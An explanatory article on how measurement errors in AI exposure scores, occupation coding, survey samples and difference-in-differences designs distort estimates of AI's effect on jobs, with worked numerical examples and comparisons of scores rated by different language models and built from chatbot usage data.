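# How measurement errors distort estimates of AI's effect on jobs

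## How researchers estimate AI's effect on jobs

Economists have been trying to measure AI's effect on employment since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. They mostly compare occupations whose work AI can do or speed up with occupations where it can do little. By late 2026 they had a good deal of evidence but disagreed about what it showed.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records and reported a 19% employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly US household survey behind the unemployment rate, and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market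 Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) found that job postings for exposed occupations had declined, but that the decline began before ChatGPT came out. By contrast, the Dallas Fed's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) found signs of AI's effect in Texas job postings. The Cleveland Fed's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) also found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people in those occupations were taking longer to find work.

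Some of this conflict is only apparent, because these researchers counted different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted people on payrolls, and traced the gap to firms hiring fewer young workers rather than losing more of them. A graduate who can't find a junior programming job and works in a café instead is missing from the payroll count for AI-exposed jobs, but is not counted as unemployed.

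Measurement error accounts for some of the rest. An error in one of these studies makes its estimate wrong, and researchers can sometimes work out by how much and in which direction. But finding an error doesn't settle whether AI is causing people to lose their jobs.

### Tasks and scores

According to a review by the think tank Brookings, researchers usually rank occupations by how much AI is likely to affect them, then check whether those at the top have fared differently from those at the bottom. To do this, they split each occupation into tasks, score the tasks for exposure to AI, attach the scores to employment data by occupation code, and compare more and less exposed occupations before and after November 2022. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

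Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, trace the idea of splitting jobs into tasks to the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane, who in 2003 treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a technology could take over and which it could help with. Researchers get the tasks from O*NET, a US Labor Department database whose *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 entries, each under the code of the occupation it belongs to. The tasks include editing marketing text for copywriters and writing supporting code for web developers.

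A list of tasks misses some of the work in a job. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point to tacit knowledge, relationships and the way one task leads into the next. They also count twelve quarterly updates since 2023 in which the database's managers re-rated, dropped or added tasks, so a score from 2023 describes a slightly different set of jobs from the one in the database today.

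The best-known scores date from that year. Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, had people and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) judge whether such a model would at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. An occupation's exposure score is roughly the share of its tasks that pass. If a job had ten equally important tasks and four passed, it would score 0.4. The New York Fed researchers used a different score from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. A task scores higher on that measure if AI could in theory do most of it, if the task appears in a sample of real AI use, and if people hand it over to the AI instead of just getting help with it.

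The two scores give very different estimates of how exposed workers are to AI. According to Lund and colleagues, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed under the 2023 ratings. Liberty Street Economics reports that under the Anthropic measure, 40% of workers are in jobs with no exposure, and fewer than 10% are in occupations that score 0.4 or more.

Neither score measures job loss. If AI halves the time a task takes, the employer may need fewer workers, or it may cut prices, sell more and need more workers. In the New York Fed's district, significantly more firms report retraining workers in exposed occupations than report hiring fewer.

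The estimated effect of AI on jobs can depend heavily on which exposure score researchers use. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) applied six scores to the same 8.88 million observations from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual US household survey. The estimated effects on employment after 2022 differed by a factor of eleven. A score that matches job descriptions against AI patents gave an estimate with the opposite sign from those based on scores produced by language models. The usual margin of error around each estimate doesn't reflect this variation because it is calculated as if the score were correct.

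### Codes and records

To link scores to people, researchers need both datasets to use the same names for jobs. US statistical agencies sort all paid work into 867 detailed occupations, each with a six-digit Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* uses the example of animal scientists, whose code is 19-1011. The first two digits stand for the life, physical and social sciences, the third for life scientists, the fourth and fifth for agricultural and food scientists, and the last for animal scientists.

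Everyone with the same occupation code gets the same score. A coronary care nurse is coded as 29-1141, registered nurse, along with nurses who may spend most of the day at a screen. The codes are also not always right. In the CPS and the ACS, coders work from the person's occupation and a very brief account of the main duties, and they mostly cannot go back and ask for more information. Coders for surveys of businesses often can, which is why, according to the Bureau, household surveys generally give less occupational detail.

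Occupation codes also change between editions of the classification. The 2010 edition had 840 codes, and O*NET uses a finer version with 1,016 occupations, 923 of which have data. Researchers convert codes between systems or editions with a table called a crosswalk. Where one old code became two new ones, they have to decide how to average the scores or divide the workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to convert scores from the 2018 edition to the 2010 codes in their payroll data. Job titles were also missing for roughly 30% of their sample. Where they could, they filled gaps with the same worker's code from another month, and they report that this barely affects their descriptive results.

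The employment side of the comparison can come from several kinds of records, and one further kind feeds the scores:

- Payroll records, from companies such as ADP that run payrolls for employers, show month by month who was on the books, at what age and in what job, but only at that company's clients.
- Household surveys such as the CPS and the ACS sample the whole population, including the self-employed and the unemployed, though the CPS in particular reaches few people in any one age group and occupation.
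- Government administrative records are a by-product of running public programmes. One example, which appears in Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, is a California tracker of unemployment-insurance claims.
- Job postings, which firms such as Lightcast collect from company sites and job boards, show what employers advertise, whether or not they go on to hire anyone.
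- Career profiles on professional networking sites let researchers follow people from job to job, provided those people keep a profile and keep it up to date.
- Chatbot logs show which tasks people bring to an AI system. They contain no employment figures, and researchers use them to build exposure scores.

A sample can mislead even when every record in it is correct. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analyse ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, far more than any monthly household survey. They use a balanced panel, which keeps only firms present in every month from January 2021 on, so that new ADP clients don't look like new jobs. This also drops every firm that opened or closed during that period, and firms that survive tend to grow faster. The results were similar when they let firms enter and leave, so the balanced panel probably doesn't explain the gap they find.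 They still warn that the sample overrepresents large firms and occupations with high exposure, and adding more records from the same clients would not correct this.

### Before and after

With scores attached, the researcher sorts occupations into groups. Some studies use exposure quintiles, five groups from least to most exposed; the New York Fed researchers simply split occupations at a score of 0.2. The comparison that follows has the name difference-in-differences. Here is one with invented numbers:

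| Occupations | Jobs, November 2022 | Jobs, mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 100,000 | 95,000 | −5% |
| Less exposed | 100,000 | 105,000 | +5% |

The first difference is the change within each group, and the second is the difference between those changes, here −5 minus +5, or −10 percentage points. The subtraction is meant to remove changes common to both groups, such as a general slowdown. It also removes any fixed difference between the groups, so it does not matter if exposed jobs have always paid better or had more openings.

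Difference-in-differences measures how much more one group changed than another, so the −10 does not mean that AI destroyed a tenth of the exposed jobs, even if AI caused the whole difference. The table has 200,000 jobs in total at both the start and the end. It would look the same if 5,000 people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs had taken less exposed ones, because each would count as a loss in the first row and a gain in the second. The method overstates the net loss when people move from one group to the other, and it cannot detect an effect that falls equally on both.

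A bigger worry is that the comparison assumes jobs in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, so they look at the years before instead. Suppose that in the three and a half years before November 2022, jobs grew by 2% in the more exposed group and 10% in the less exposed group. The exposed group was then already falling behind by 8 points before ChatGPT was released. This is called a pre-trend. If it simply continued, 8 points of the 10-point gap would have appeared anyway, leaving only 2 to attribute to AI. A pre-trend can also make the plain comparison understate the effect. If the exposed group had been growing 4 points faster beforehand, the change in the gap would be 14 points rather than 10.

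Subtracting the old trend can also mislead, because that trend might not have continued even without AI. The years before ChatGPT are an especially poor guide because they include the pandemic. Ogut and Yin's data failed the standard check for parallel trends, mostly in 2020 and 2021. They present their estimates as a way of reconciling the scores and don't interpret them as the effect of AI.

The New York Fed researchers repeated the comparison for every quarter, measuring each against the last quarter before ChatGPT's release (a method called an event study). If AI were the cause, the gap should stay near zero until late 2022 and then widen. In their data, it opened earlier, showed no clear additional break after the release, and levelled off after 2023. This makes it hard to attribute the decline to AI. AI could still have taken over from an earlier cause that had faded, because the chart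 would look much the same in that case.

Other changes also affected AI-exposed occupations at about the same time. Brookings notes that occupations differ in pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers, and that these differences could explain why their employment has diverged. Interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Any of these factors can look like an effect of AI if it hurt AI-exposed jobs more, or hide one if it hurt other jobs more.

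The choice of start date also affects the estimate. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but employers did not change how they worked immediately. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 might be the first year in which AI use at work was widespread enough for its effect on graduates to be detectable, so they compare 2026 with the four previous years instead of comparing the periods before and after the release. If they are right about the timing, a study that averages over everything since late 2022 combines several years without a detectable effect with a short period that has one, and so underestimates the current effect.

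### What random error does to an estimate

Some of these errors have a predictable effect. Call an occupation's true exposure E and the error in its score u, so that the researcher sees only E + u. Classical measurement error is the case where u is random, unrelated to the true exposure and to anything else that moves employment. The estimated effect then comes out, on average, as the true effect multiplied by

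Var(E) / (Var(E) + Var(u))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a set of values is spread. Say that true exposure has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1. The fraction is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and a true effect of 10 shows up as 8. Economists call this attenuation. It happens because luck has pushed some barely exposed occupations up the ranking, where they sit among the truly exposed ones without sharing their losses and dilute the average.

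More data does not help. With ten times as many workers and the same scores, the researcher gets a more precise estimate of 8.

Measurement noise in AI exposure shrinks the estimated effect, and controlling for a variable correlated with true exposure can shrink it further. Suppose true exposure has a variance of 4, the noise has a variance of 1, and the real effect is 10. Without controls, the estimate is 10 × 4 / (4 + 1), or 8. If education accounts for half the variance in true exposure and none of the noise, adjusting for it cuts the useful variance to 2, and the estimate falls to 10 × 2 / (2 + 1), or about 6.7. This would happen even if education had no direct effect on employment. So when an estimate shrinks after a control is added, the control may have exposed a false finding, or it may only have removed signal and left the noise.

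Random error in the *outcome*, such as a survey's count of employed 23-year-olds, does not change the average estimate but widens the uncertainty around it. A study using a small survey can therefore find no significant effect when there is a moderate one, so it makes sense to check how large an effect the margin of error allows.

If all the error in exposure scores were classical, the true job loss would probably be larger than the estimate. Non-classical measurement error, which is related to true exposure, can bias the estimate in either direction. A score that rates highly exposed occupations too high and the others too low makes the estimated effect per point too small, because the scores spread out more than true exposure does. A score that bunches occupations toward the middle makes the estimated effect too large. For example, if a true difference of 10 points appears as 5, a 10% loss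 of jobs is estimated as 2% per point instead of 1%. Error can also be related to something else that affects hiring. If a score ran too high for occupations that firms had overstaffed in the pandemic and were now trimming, those cuts would be attributed to AI. If it ran too high for occupations that happened to be growing, it could shrink a real loss or turn it into an apparent gain. Yin and Ogut, who derive a formula for the bias in scores based on chatbot logs, found that changing only the source of the logs could reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

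## Exposure scores produced by language models

Most headline-making studies of AI and jobs use a single set of exposure scores, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* Eloundou and colleagues released the scores as a preprint in 2023 and published them in *Science* in 2024. Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated job tasks, and later researchers have often used GPT-4's ratings. Any mistake in those ratings affects every study that uses them, so these studies may agree only because they share the same error.

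### From ratings to scores

A task has direct exposure if a language model by itself, for example through a chat window, could halve the time it takes. For other tasks, the model could do this only with added software, such as a tool that connects it to a company's records. A task has no exposure if the model couldn't halve the time even with added software. The rubric also has a class for tasks that need the model to handle images, but the scores group these with the tasks that need added software.

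Take an invented occupation, the membership coordinator at a museum, with ten equally important tasks:

| Class | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure | Write renewal letters; draft the newsletter; summarise visitor comments | 3 |
| Exposure with added software | Update member records; match payments to accounts; answer questions about a member's account; fill the volunteer rota | 4 |
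| No exposure | Greet members at events; set out chairs; hand out cards at the desk | 3 |

Eloundou and colleagues calculate three scores from these classes. Alpha counts only the directly exposed tasks, beta adds the software tasks at half weight, and the third adds them at full weight. The last column below shows a second invented occupation with five directly exposed tasks and five with no exposure.

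| Score | Weight on software tasks | Membership coordinator | Second occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0 | 3 / 10 = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Beta | 0.5 | (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full weight | 1 | (3 + 4) / 10 = 0.7 | 0.5 |

The coordinator is less exposed than the other occupation under alpha but more exposed under the full-weight score. The weight therefore affects how occupations rank as well as their scores, so changing it may move some occupations from the exposed group to the comparison group.

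Eloundou and colleagues prefer beta. Its half weight amounts to assuming that firms will soon adopt roughly half of the software that is technically feasible, but it isn't based on a count of what firms had built. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data could settle the weight, because it depends on how much a speed-up should count today if it needs software nobody has made yet. Data could show which weight best predicts AI use or job losses. That would be a good reason to use that weight for forecasting, but it wouldn't settle how much unrealised potential should count as exposure.

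Mouchel and colleagues then checked how much the choice matters. They had seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET. Each model rated the pairs with and without background material, which consisted of passages from news articles and research abstracts, survey data on working conditions, and instructions to split the task into steps and rate it by the step that takes up most of the time. The researchers combined the seven sets of ratings with and without adjusting them to match how people use Claude.

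Most of the difference between the new ratings and the 2023 ones was in tasks classed as needing added software. When those tasks get the usual half weight, the version adjusted to Claude use gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores, but it gives more when only direct exposure counts.

Whether new ratings raise or lower an occupation's exposure score can depend on the weight given to tasks that need software. Suppose the 2023 ratings counted one of an occupation's ten tasks as directly exposed and six as needing software, while the new ratings counted two of each. With no weight on the software tasks, the occupation scores 0.1 under the 2023 ratings and 0.2 under the new ones. At half weight, it scores 0.4 under the 2023 ratings and 0.3 under the new ones. The two scores are equal at a weight of a quarter.

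Some of the difference also comes from a change in what counts as added software. The 2026 rubric assumes a chatbot that can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs through the worker's own account. In 2023, those abilities would have counted as added software. A task can therefore change class without any change in the job, and a researcher who mixes scores from the two years would be comparing different definitions.

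### The same tasks, rated by different models

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, kept the 2023 rubric and tasks and changed only the rater, using ChatGPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement fell as low as 57%. Some agreement would occur by chance. Two raters who each randomly put 60% of tasks in the same class and 20% in each of two others would agree on 44% of tasks.

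Models can give the same occupation very different scores. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. Claude also gave high scores to managers of all kinds, from chief executives to factory-floor supervisors, while Gemini gave them very low ones. Lund and colleagues note that the largest disagreements in this replication were in supervisory jobs and in jobs that mix cognitive and physical tasks. The rubric seems to work best for tasks that are plainly physical or plainly writing. It's much less clear what it would mean to halve the time a supervisor spends dealing with a difficult crew.

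Accounts of the paper disagree about what its headline range of 14% to 51% measures. Yin's university, Northwestern, describes it in *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes it as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. The Financial Times likewise reports that the share of jobs at risk runs from under 15% to 50%.

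The 14% and 51% figures are more likely to be mean exposure, because the paper's abstract describes a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure, and 51 divided by 14 is 3.6. Yin said in an interview with the university that one model put the share of highly exposed occupations at 3% and another at 51%. Figures from an interview are less reliable, but a wider gap in this share is to be expected. Many occupations score close to any cutoff, so a moderate rise in the average can move many of them above it.

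These differences also affected the employment estimates. In a difference-in-differences comparison of individual workers, the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on the rater. Across counties, the estimate changed from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant.

The 2.4-fold difference may come partly from how widely each model spreads its scores. If one model bunches its scores together, the estimated effect per point is larger, even if the model ranks occupations in the same order as the others. Ogut and Yin used ratings from the same four models, including GPT-4, and their estimates for employment after 2022 ranged only from −0.197 to −0.262. Their estimate using an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which links progress in AI to the abilities each job needs, also fell in that range. The elevenfold difference among the estimates from their six scores comes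 entirely from Webb's patent-based score, which gave an estimate of 0.023, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Differences in units can't explain why the county estimate changed sign from one model's ratings to another's, though. The models must have ranked the counties' exposure differently. Because the positive estimate was statistically insignificant, the sign change is evidence that the county result is fragile, but only weak evidence that higher exposure goes with job growth under any of the ratings.

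### Order and level

Most of the evidence suggests that different models produce similar rankings. In Ogut and Yin's data, the scores from four models have correlations above 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Yet Yin told Northwestern that the same models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". Both could be true if the remark was about direct exposure alone, because raters who agree that AI could speed up a task may still disagree about whether that would require added software.

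*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses a different rubric, scoring tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The average occupation score was 29.0 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 29.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 33.1 with GLM-5.3. Gemini's scores had a correlation of about 0.97 with each of the other two models' scores.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, also found similar scores whichever model they used. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what percentage of each task AI could do at five stages of development, from machine learning before ChatGPT to agents that carry out whole workflows. The exposure of customer service representatives, for example, rose from about 50% with early chatbots to above 80% with models that reason step by step. The two models' answers may have been so close because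 the prompt described what AI could do at each stage, which left them less room to rely on their own assumptions about current AI.

The broadest test is a British study, *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models rated 44 work activities in each of 25 occupational groups. The study weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their own job. It used a threshold of 25% of time saved by AI, instead of the 50% in the 2023 rubric, so its score levels aren't comparable with those from that rubric. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. Rank correlations between models, which compare only the order of jobs, were between 0.74 and 0.92.

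Running the same model again hardly changed the ranking by exposure score. Switching to another version from the same company changed it as much as switching to another company's model. To measure how much the choice of model matters, researchers therefore need to test old and new models as well as models from several companies.

These results show that the estimated number of exposed workers depends mostly on which language model produces the scores. Studies that compare more and less exposed occupations need only the ranking of occupations, which is more reliable.

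### Carrying the disagreement into an estimate

Henseke and colleagues use each worker's rank instead of the score, and average over the raters. Averaging raises the reliability of the ranking, the share of its variance that isn't noise, from 0.75 with one rater to 0.96 with nine. If the variance of true exposure is 3 and one rater's noise adds 1, the reliability is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. Averaging nine raters cuts the noise variance to a ninth, and 3 / (3 + 1/9) is 0.96. If that noise is classical measurement error, a true effect of 10 would be estimated as 7.5 with one rater and as 9.6 with the average. Ogut and Yin get similar factors for single raters, from 0.775 for Gemini 2.5 to 0.850 for ChatGPT-5. Random disagreement between raters would therefore make a study with one rater understate the effect by roughly 15% to 25%.

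They also run every analysis nine times, once per rater, and combine the results with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for missing data. The total variance is

W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average sampling variance of the estimates, B is the variance between raters and m is the number of raters. Suppose each of nine estimates has a standard error of 0.01, so that W is 0.0001, and that B is 0.0009. The total is then 0.0011, which makes the combined standard error about 0.033, more than three times what any single study would report. Differences between raters account for 91% of the total.

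The formula made little difference to the result for pay. After 2022, the pay gap between British occupations a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking narrowed by about 2%. The gap narrowed whichever of the nine raters' scores were used, and disagreement between raters accounted for about a twentieth of the uncertainty. But the narrowing began before ChatGPT, so the agreement between raters doesn't show that AI caused it.

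With all nine raters, online job adverts for more exposed occupations fell relative to the rest after 2022. Henseke and colleagues then allowed adverts for jobs that people can do from home to follow their own path over time. After this adjustment, the estimate was positive and significant with seven of the raters and slightly negative with the other two, and the combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Differences between raters made up 92% of the uncertainty before the adjustment and 98% after it, because the advert data were so plentiful that there was almost no sampling error. An ordinary standard error would have left out the differences between raters.

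### The circularity objection

Yin and colleagues also object that "the approach is circular" because it uses the technology under study to measure that technology's reach. Adding more raters wouldn't resolve this objection. Equitable Growth likewise notes that these scores assume, among other things, that a chatbot can assess itself.

The scores aren't strictly circular, because employment records don't depend on GPT-4's 2023 answers and can still support or contradict them. But a model learns what AI can do from its training text, which may include exaggerated claims about AI or, for newer models, the 2023 paper itself. Models trained on much the same text could all be wrong in the same direction.

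Averaging doesn't remove an error that every rater shares. Henseke and colleagues say such an error can affect ratings but acknowledge that they can't estimate it. Ogut and Yin found little correlation between the four models' errors after removing what the models had in common, but this would also remove any shared error. When they simulated data in which every rater had the same distortion, their test for distortion gave a result close to zero.

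Newer models might be better judges of exposure because they have more information about what AI can now do. The Financial Times newsletter makes this point about GPT-5, which rated jobs about twice as exposed as GPT-4 did. But newer models don't always give higher scores. Gemini 2.5 gave the lowest average in the replication by Yin and colleagues. The newsletter also reports that GPT-4's ratings are the closest match to measured use of AI. That comparison may favour GPT-4, because the best-known usage measure, Anthropic's, gives no credit to tasks that the 2023 ratings classed as not exposed.

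Human ratings are one outside check on a language model's exposure scores. Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of 2,087 work activities. This isn't much reassurance, because they disagreed on about a third of the activities and people can also be wrong about AI.

Another approach is to give the model evidence, which Mouchel and colleagues (2026) argue for in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, along with repeating the measurement as AI changes. In the later study with seven models, they found that background material mainly shifted the level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking. This is mildly reassuring about older rankings. It would be more reassuring if the material were neutral, but the researchers warn that news reports about AI may be promotional.

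Researchers can also check the scores against how people use AI. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), tasks classed as directly exposed in the 2023 ratings account for 68% of Claude use, and those classed as not exposed account for 3%. So the ratings do separate tasks that people bring to a chatbot from tasks that they rarely do.

These scores are much worse at predicting which workers use AI. Ogut and Yin compared their combined score with a 2024 survey in which workers reported whether they used AI at work. Across 333 occupations the correlation was 0.22, so the score accounts for about 5% of the variation (0.22 squared). Noise in the survey probably explains part of the weak correlation, since the survey can't have reached many people in each occupation. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues also conclude from their survey that exposure scores explain "some, but far from all"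 of the variation in use (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use AI, so people with the same exposure score often differ in whether they use it.

The last kind of check is whether the scores predict what happens to jobs. According to Lund and colleagues, Frank and co-authors combined five older and newer exposure measures. No single measure did well, but the combination explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region explained.

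If a researcher picks the exposure measure that best predicts unemployment and then uses it to show that AI raises unemployment, the reasoning is partly circular, because the measure was chosen for that relationship. A score can also predict unemployment because it tracks some feature of the work unrelated to AI.

### Exposure and cognitive work

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that some exposure scores measure cognitive work rather than AI itself. Across 773 occupations, GPT-4's 2023 scores have a correlation of 0.70 with an index of the cognitive ability a job needs and −0.83 with an index of manual ability. The Felten index has correlations of 0.85 and −0.91 with the same two indexes. Webb's patent-based score has a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive content and almost none with the other two scores.

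Ogut and Yin's results support Rai on the overlap. They took 232 occupational attributes from O\*NET, none of them AI scores, and calculated the single combination that captures the most variation between jobs. Reading comprehension and working with computers raise an occupation's score on this scale, while manual dexterity and strength lower it. The scale's rank correlation was 0.87 with their combined exposure score and −0.07 with Webb's score. Sorting jobs from manual to desk-based could therefore largely reproduce the combined ranking.

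I don't think it follows that the scores fail to measure AI exposure.

Language models work with text, so any accurate measure of what they can do would give desk jobs higher scores than manual ones. GPT-4's scores have a correlation of 0.70 with jobs' cognitive content, which leaves about half the variation in the scores unexplained (0.70 squared is 0.49). It is unclear whether that half contains information about AI or mostly noise.

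Rai's test controls for cognitive content. Occupations with higher exposure scores pay more, but the association reverses with this control. The well-known divergence in pay between exposed and unexposed jobs before ChatGPT also shrinks to almost nothing.

Adding controls would shrink the estimate somewhat even if the effect were real, because the controls remove some of the true variation in exposure but none of the noise. Suppose 80% of the variance in a score is true exposure, about the middle of Ogut and Yin's range, and cognitive content accounts for 49 of those 80 points. If the true effect is 10, controlling for cognitive content lowers the estimate from 8 to about 6. But random noise can't reverse the estimate's sign, so Rai is probably right that exposed jobs pay more mainly because cognitive jobs pay more.

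Webb's score avoids the overlap but isn't necessarily a better measure of exposure to chatbots. It dates from 2020, so it relies on patents from before ChatGPT. Ogut and Yin tested whether their six measures reflect one underlying quantity, and Webb's was the only one that did not fit. They treat it as a measure of something different. Rai notes that nobody has yet shown that it measures AI exposure correctly either.

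Because of the overlap, employment studies that compare more and less exposed occupations are largely comparing desk work with manual work. Their estimates can therefore include the effects of anything else that affected the two differently after 2022. Employment in highly exposed occupations rose in 2020 and 2021 as professional work moved online, which made the later years look worse. Ogut and Yin's combined estimate for employment after 2022 is −0.239, but it becomes 0.042 when they leave out the pandemic years. With a standard error of 0.114, the range is roughly −0.18 to 0.27, so the estimate no longer shows a clear loss, though a moderate one is still possible.

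One way around this is to compare desk jobs only with other desk jobs, but exposure scores agree least there. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, the correlation between the new scores and beta is above 0.91 across all tasks, and it falls to between 0.38 and 0.43 when the researchers screen out physical tasks. Part of that drop is expected, because the two scores measure different things and the remaining tasks are more alike. The drop also suggests, however, that much of the agreement between exposure scores comes from separating physical tasks from the rest, and that the results of a study limited to desk work would depend heavily on which score the researcher picked.

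## Exposure scores built from chatbot conversations

Since 2025, Anthropic has published summaries of how people use Claude, called the Anthropic Economic Index, and researchers have turned them into exposure scores. Unlike ratings of job tasks, which are opinions about what AI could do, these scores measure actual use, but only by Anthropic's customers.

### From conversations to a score

The index starts with a sample of conversations. A program called Clio converts the text of each conversation and each O\*NET task description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then assigns each conversation to the task with the closest numbers. Each occupation's share of conversations is the sum of its tasks' shares. Five releases cover December 2024 to February 2026. The last three separate the consumer service, Claude.ai, from enterprise use, in which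 a company's own software sends requests to Claude.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined these records with the 2023 rubric into a score called observed exposure, which the New York Fed researchers used. It counts exposed tasks that appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. Automated use gets full weight, and use in which people mainly get help gets half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also test this distinction in payroll data. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

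The museum's membership coordinator has ten tasks that each take a tenth of the day. If people often use Claude for help with renewal letters and newsletters, and museums' software uses it to answer account questions without any staff involved, the job's observed exposure is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 10, or 0.2, compared with a beta score of 0.5.

Usage data show the gap between what AI could do and what people use it for. Under the 2023 ratings, AI could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic found that Claude covered only 33%. The ratings also class authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Claude's records contained no sign of anyone using it for that. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations that scored zero.

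Building the score involves several judgment calls, such as how much use a task needs before it counts and how much less weight to give getting help with a task than handing it over to Claude. Anthropic reports that occupations keep almost the same order whichever choices it makes. But every version uses Claude's records and the 2023 ratings, so comparing versions can't reveal errors in either.

The split between automation and help also depends on which product people use. In its June report on the index, Anthropic (2026) found that the median conversation producing a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat products but only one prompt in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The same task could therefore get half weight or full weight without any change in what AI can do.

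### Whose work the records show

Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's share of conversations by its share of US employment. The result, called a representation ratio, is 1 if an occupation appears in the records in proportion to its employment.

| Occupations | Share of employment | Share of consumer conversations | Ratio | Share of enterprise conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32% | 9.4 | 52% | 15.3 |
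| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.01 |

On Claude's consumer service, computer and mathematical work generates nearly 120 times as many conversations per worker as food preparation. Some of that gap reflects a real difference in how many workers use AI. In a 2024 worker survey that Yin and Ogut also use, 55% of computer and mathematical workers had used AI at work, nearly six times the 10% share among food preparation workers. The rest comes from how often people use AI and who chooses Claude. Of those who used AI at work, 12% used Claude and 73% used ChatGPT.

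Claude's user base, to which Yin and Ogut attribute the skew, explains only part of it, because the records show what a conversation was about, not the user's job. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, 23% were managers, yet management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude mostly for work that O\*NET lists under other occupations. A low ratio can therefore mean that an occupation's workers rarely use Claude, or that they use it for tasks counted under other occupations.

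Matching conversations to tasks also creates errors. Bick and colleagues point out that an O\*NET task combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy a contract is drafting a legal document, but a program that sees only the text may classify the conversation as editing. In OpenAI's data, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include this task.

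To check the chat records, researchers asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did and which they used AI for. They then compared the answers with data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. No two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the chat data and 22% in the survey.

Part of this disagreement comes from the survey. A worker whose list of ten tasks didn't include editing couldn't report using AI to edit. So the survey probably understates generic uses, while the chat data overstate them.

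### How a skewed score biases an estimate

Yin and Ogut work out what this kind of error does to an estimated effect on jobs. They write the score as λE + v. E is an occupation's true exposure, and λ (lambda) is how much the score rises on average when true exposure rises by one point. The remainder, v, is everything in the score that is uncorrelated with true exposure. If β is the true effect of one point of exposure (unrelated to the beta score), the estimate tends toward

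βλκ / (λ²κ + 1)

where κ (kappa) is the variance of E divided by the variance of v. When λ is 1, this is the formula for classical measurement error, and the estimate can only be too small.

If the true effect is 10, then with λ = 1 and κ = 1 the estimate is 10 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 5, half the true effect. With λ = 0.25 and κ = 16, it is 10 × 4 / (1 + 1) = 20, twice the true effect. In the second case, a true gap of four points between two occupations appears as one point. This alone would make the estimated effect per point four times as large as the true one, but noise halves it.

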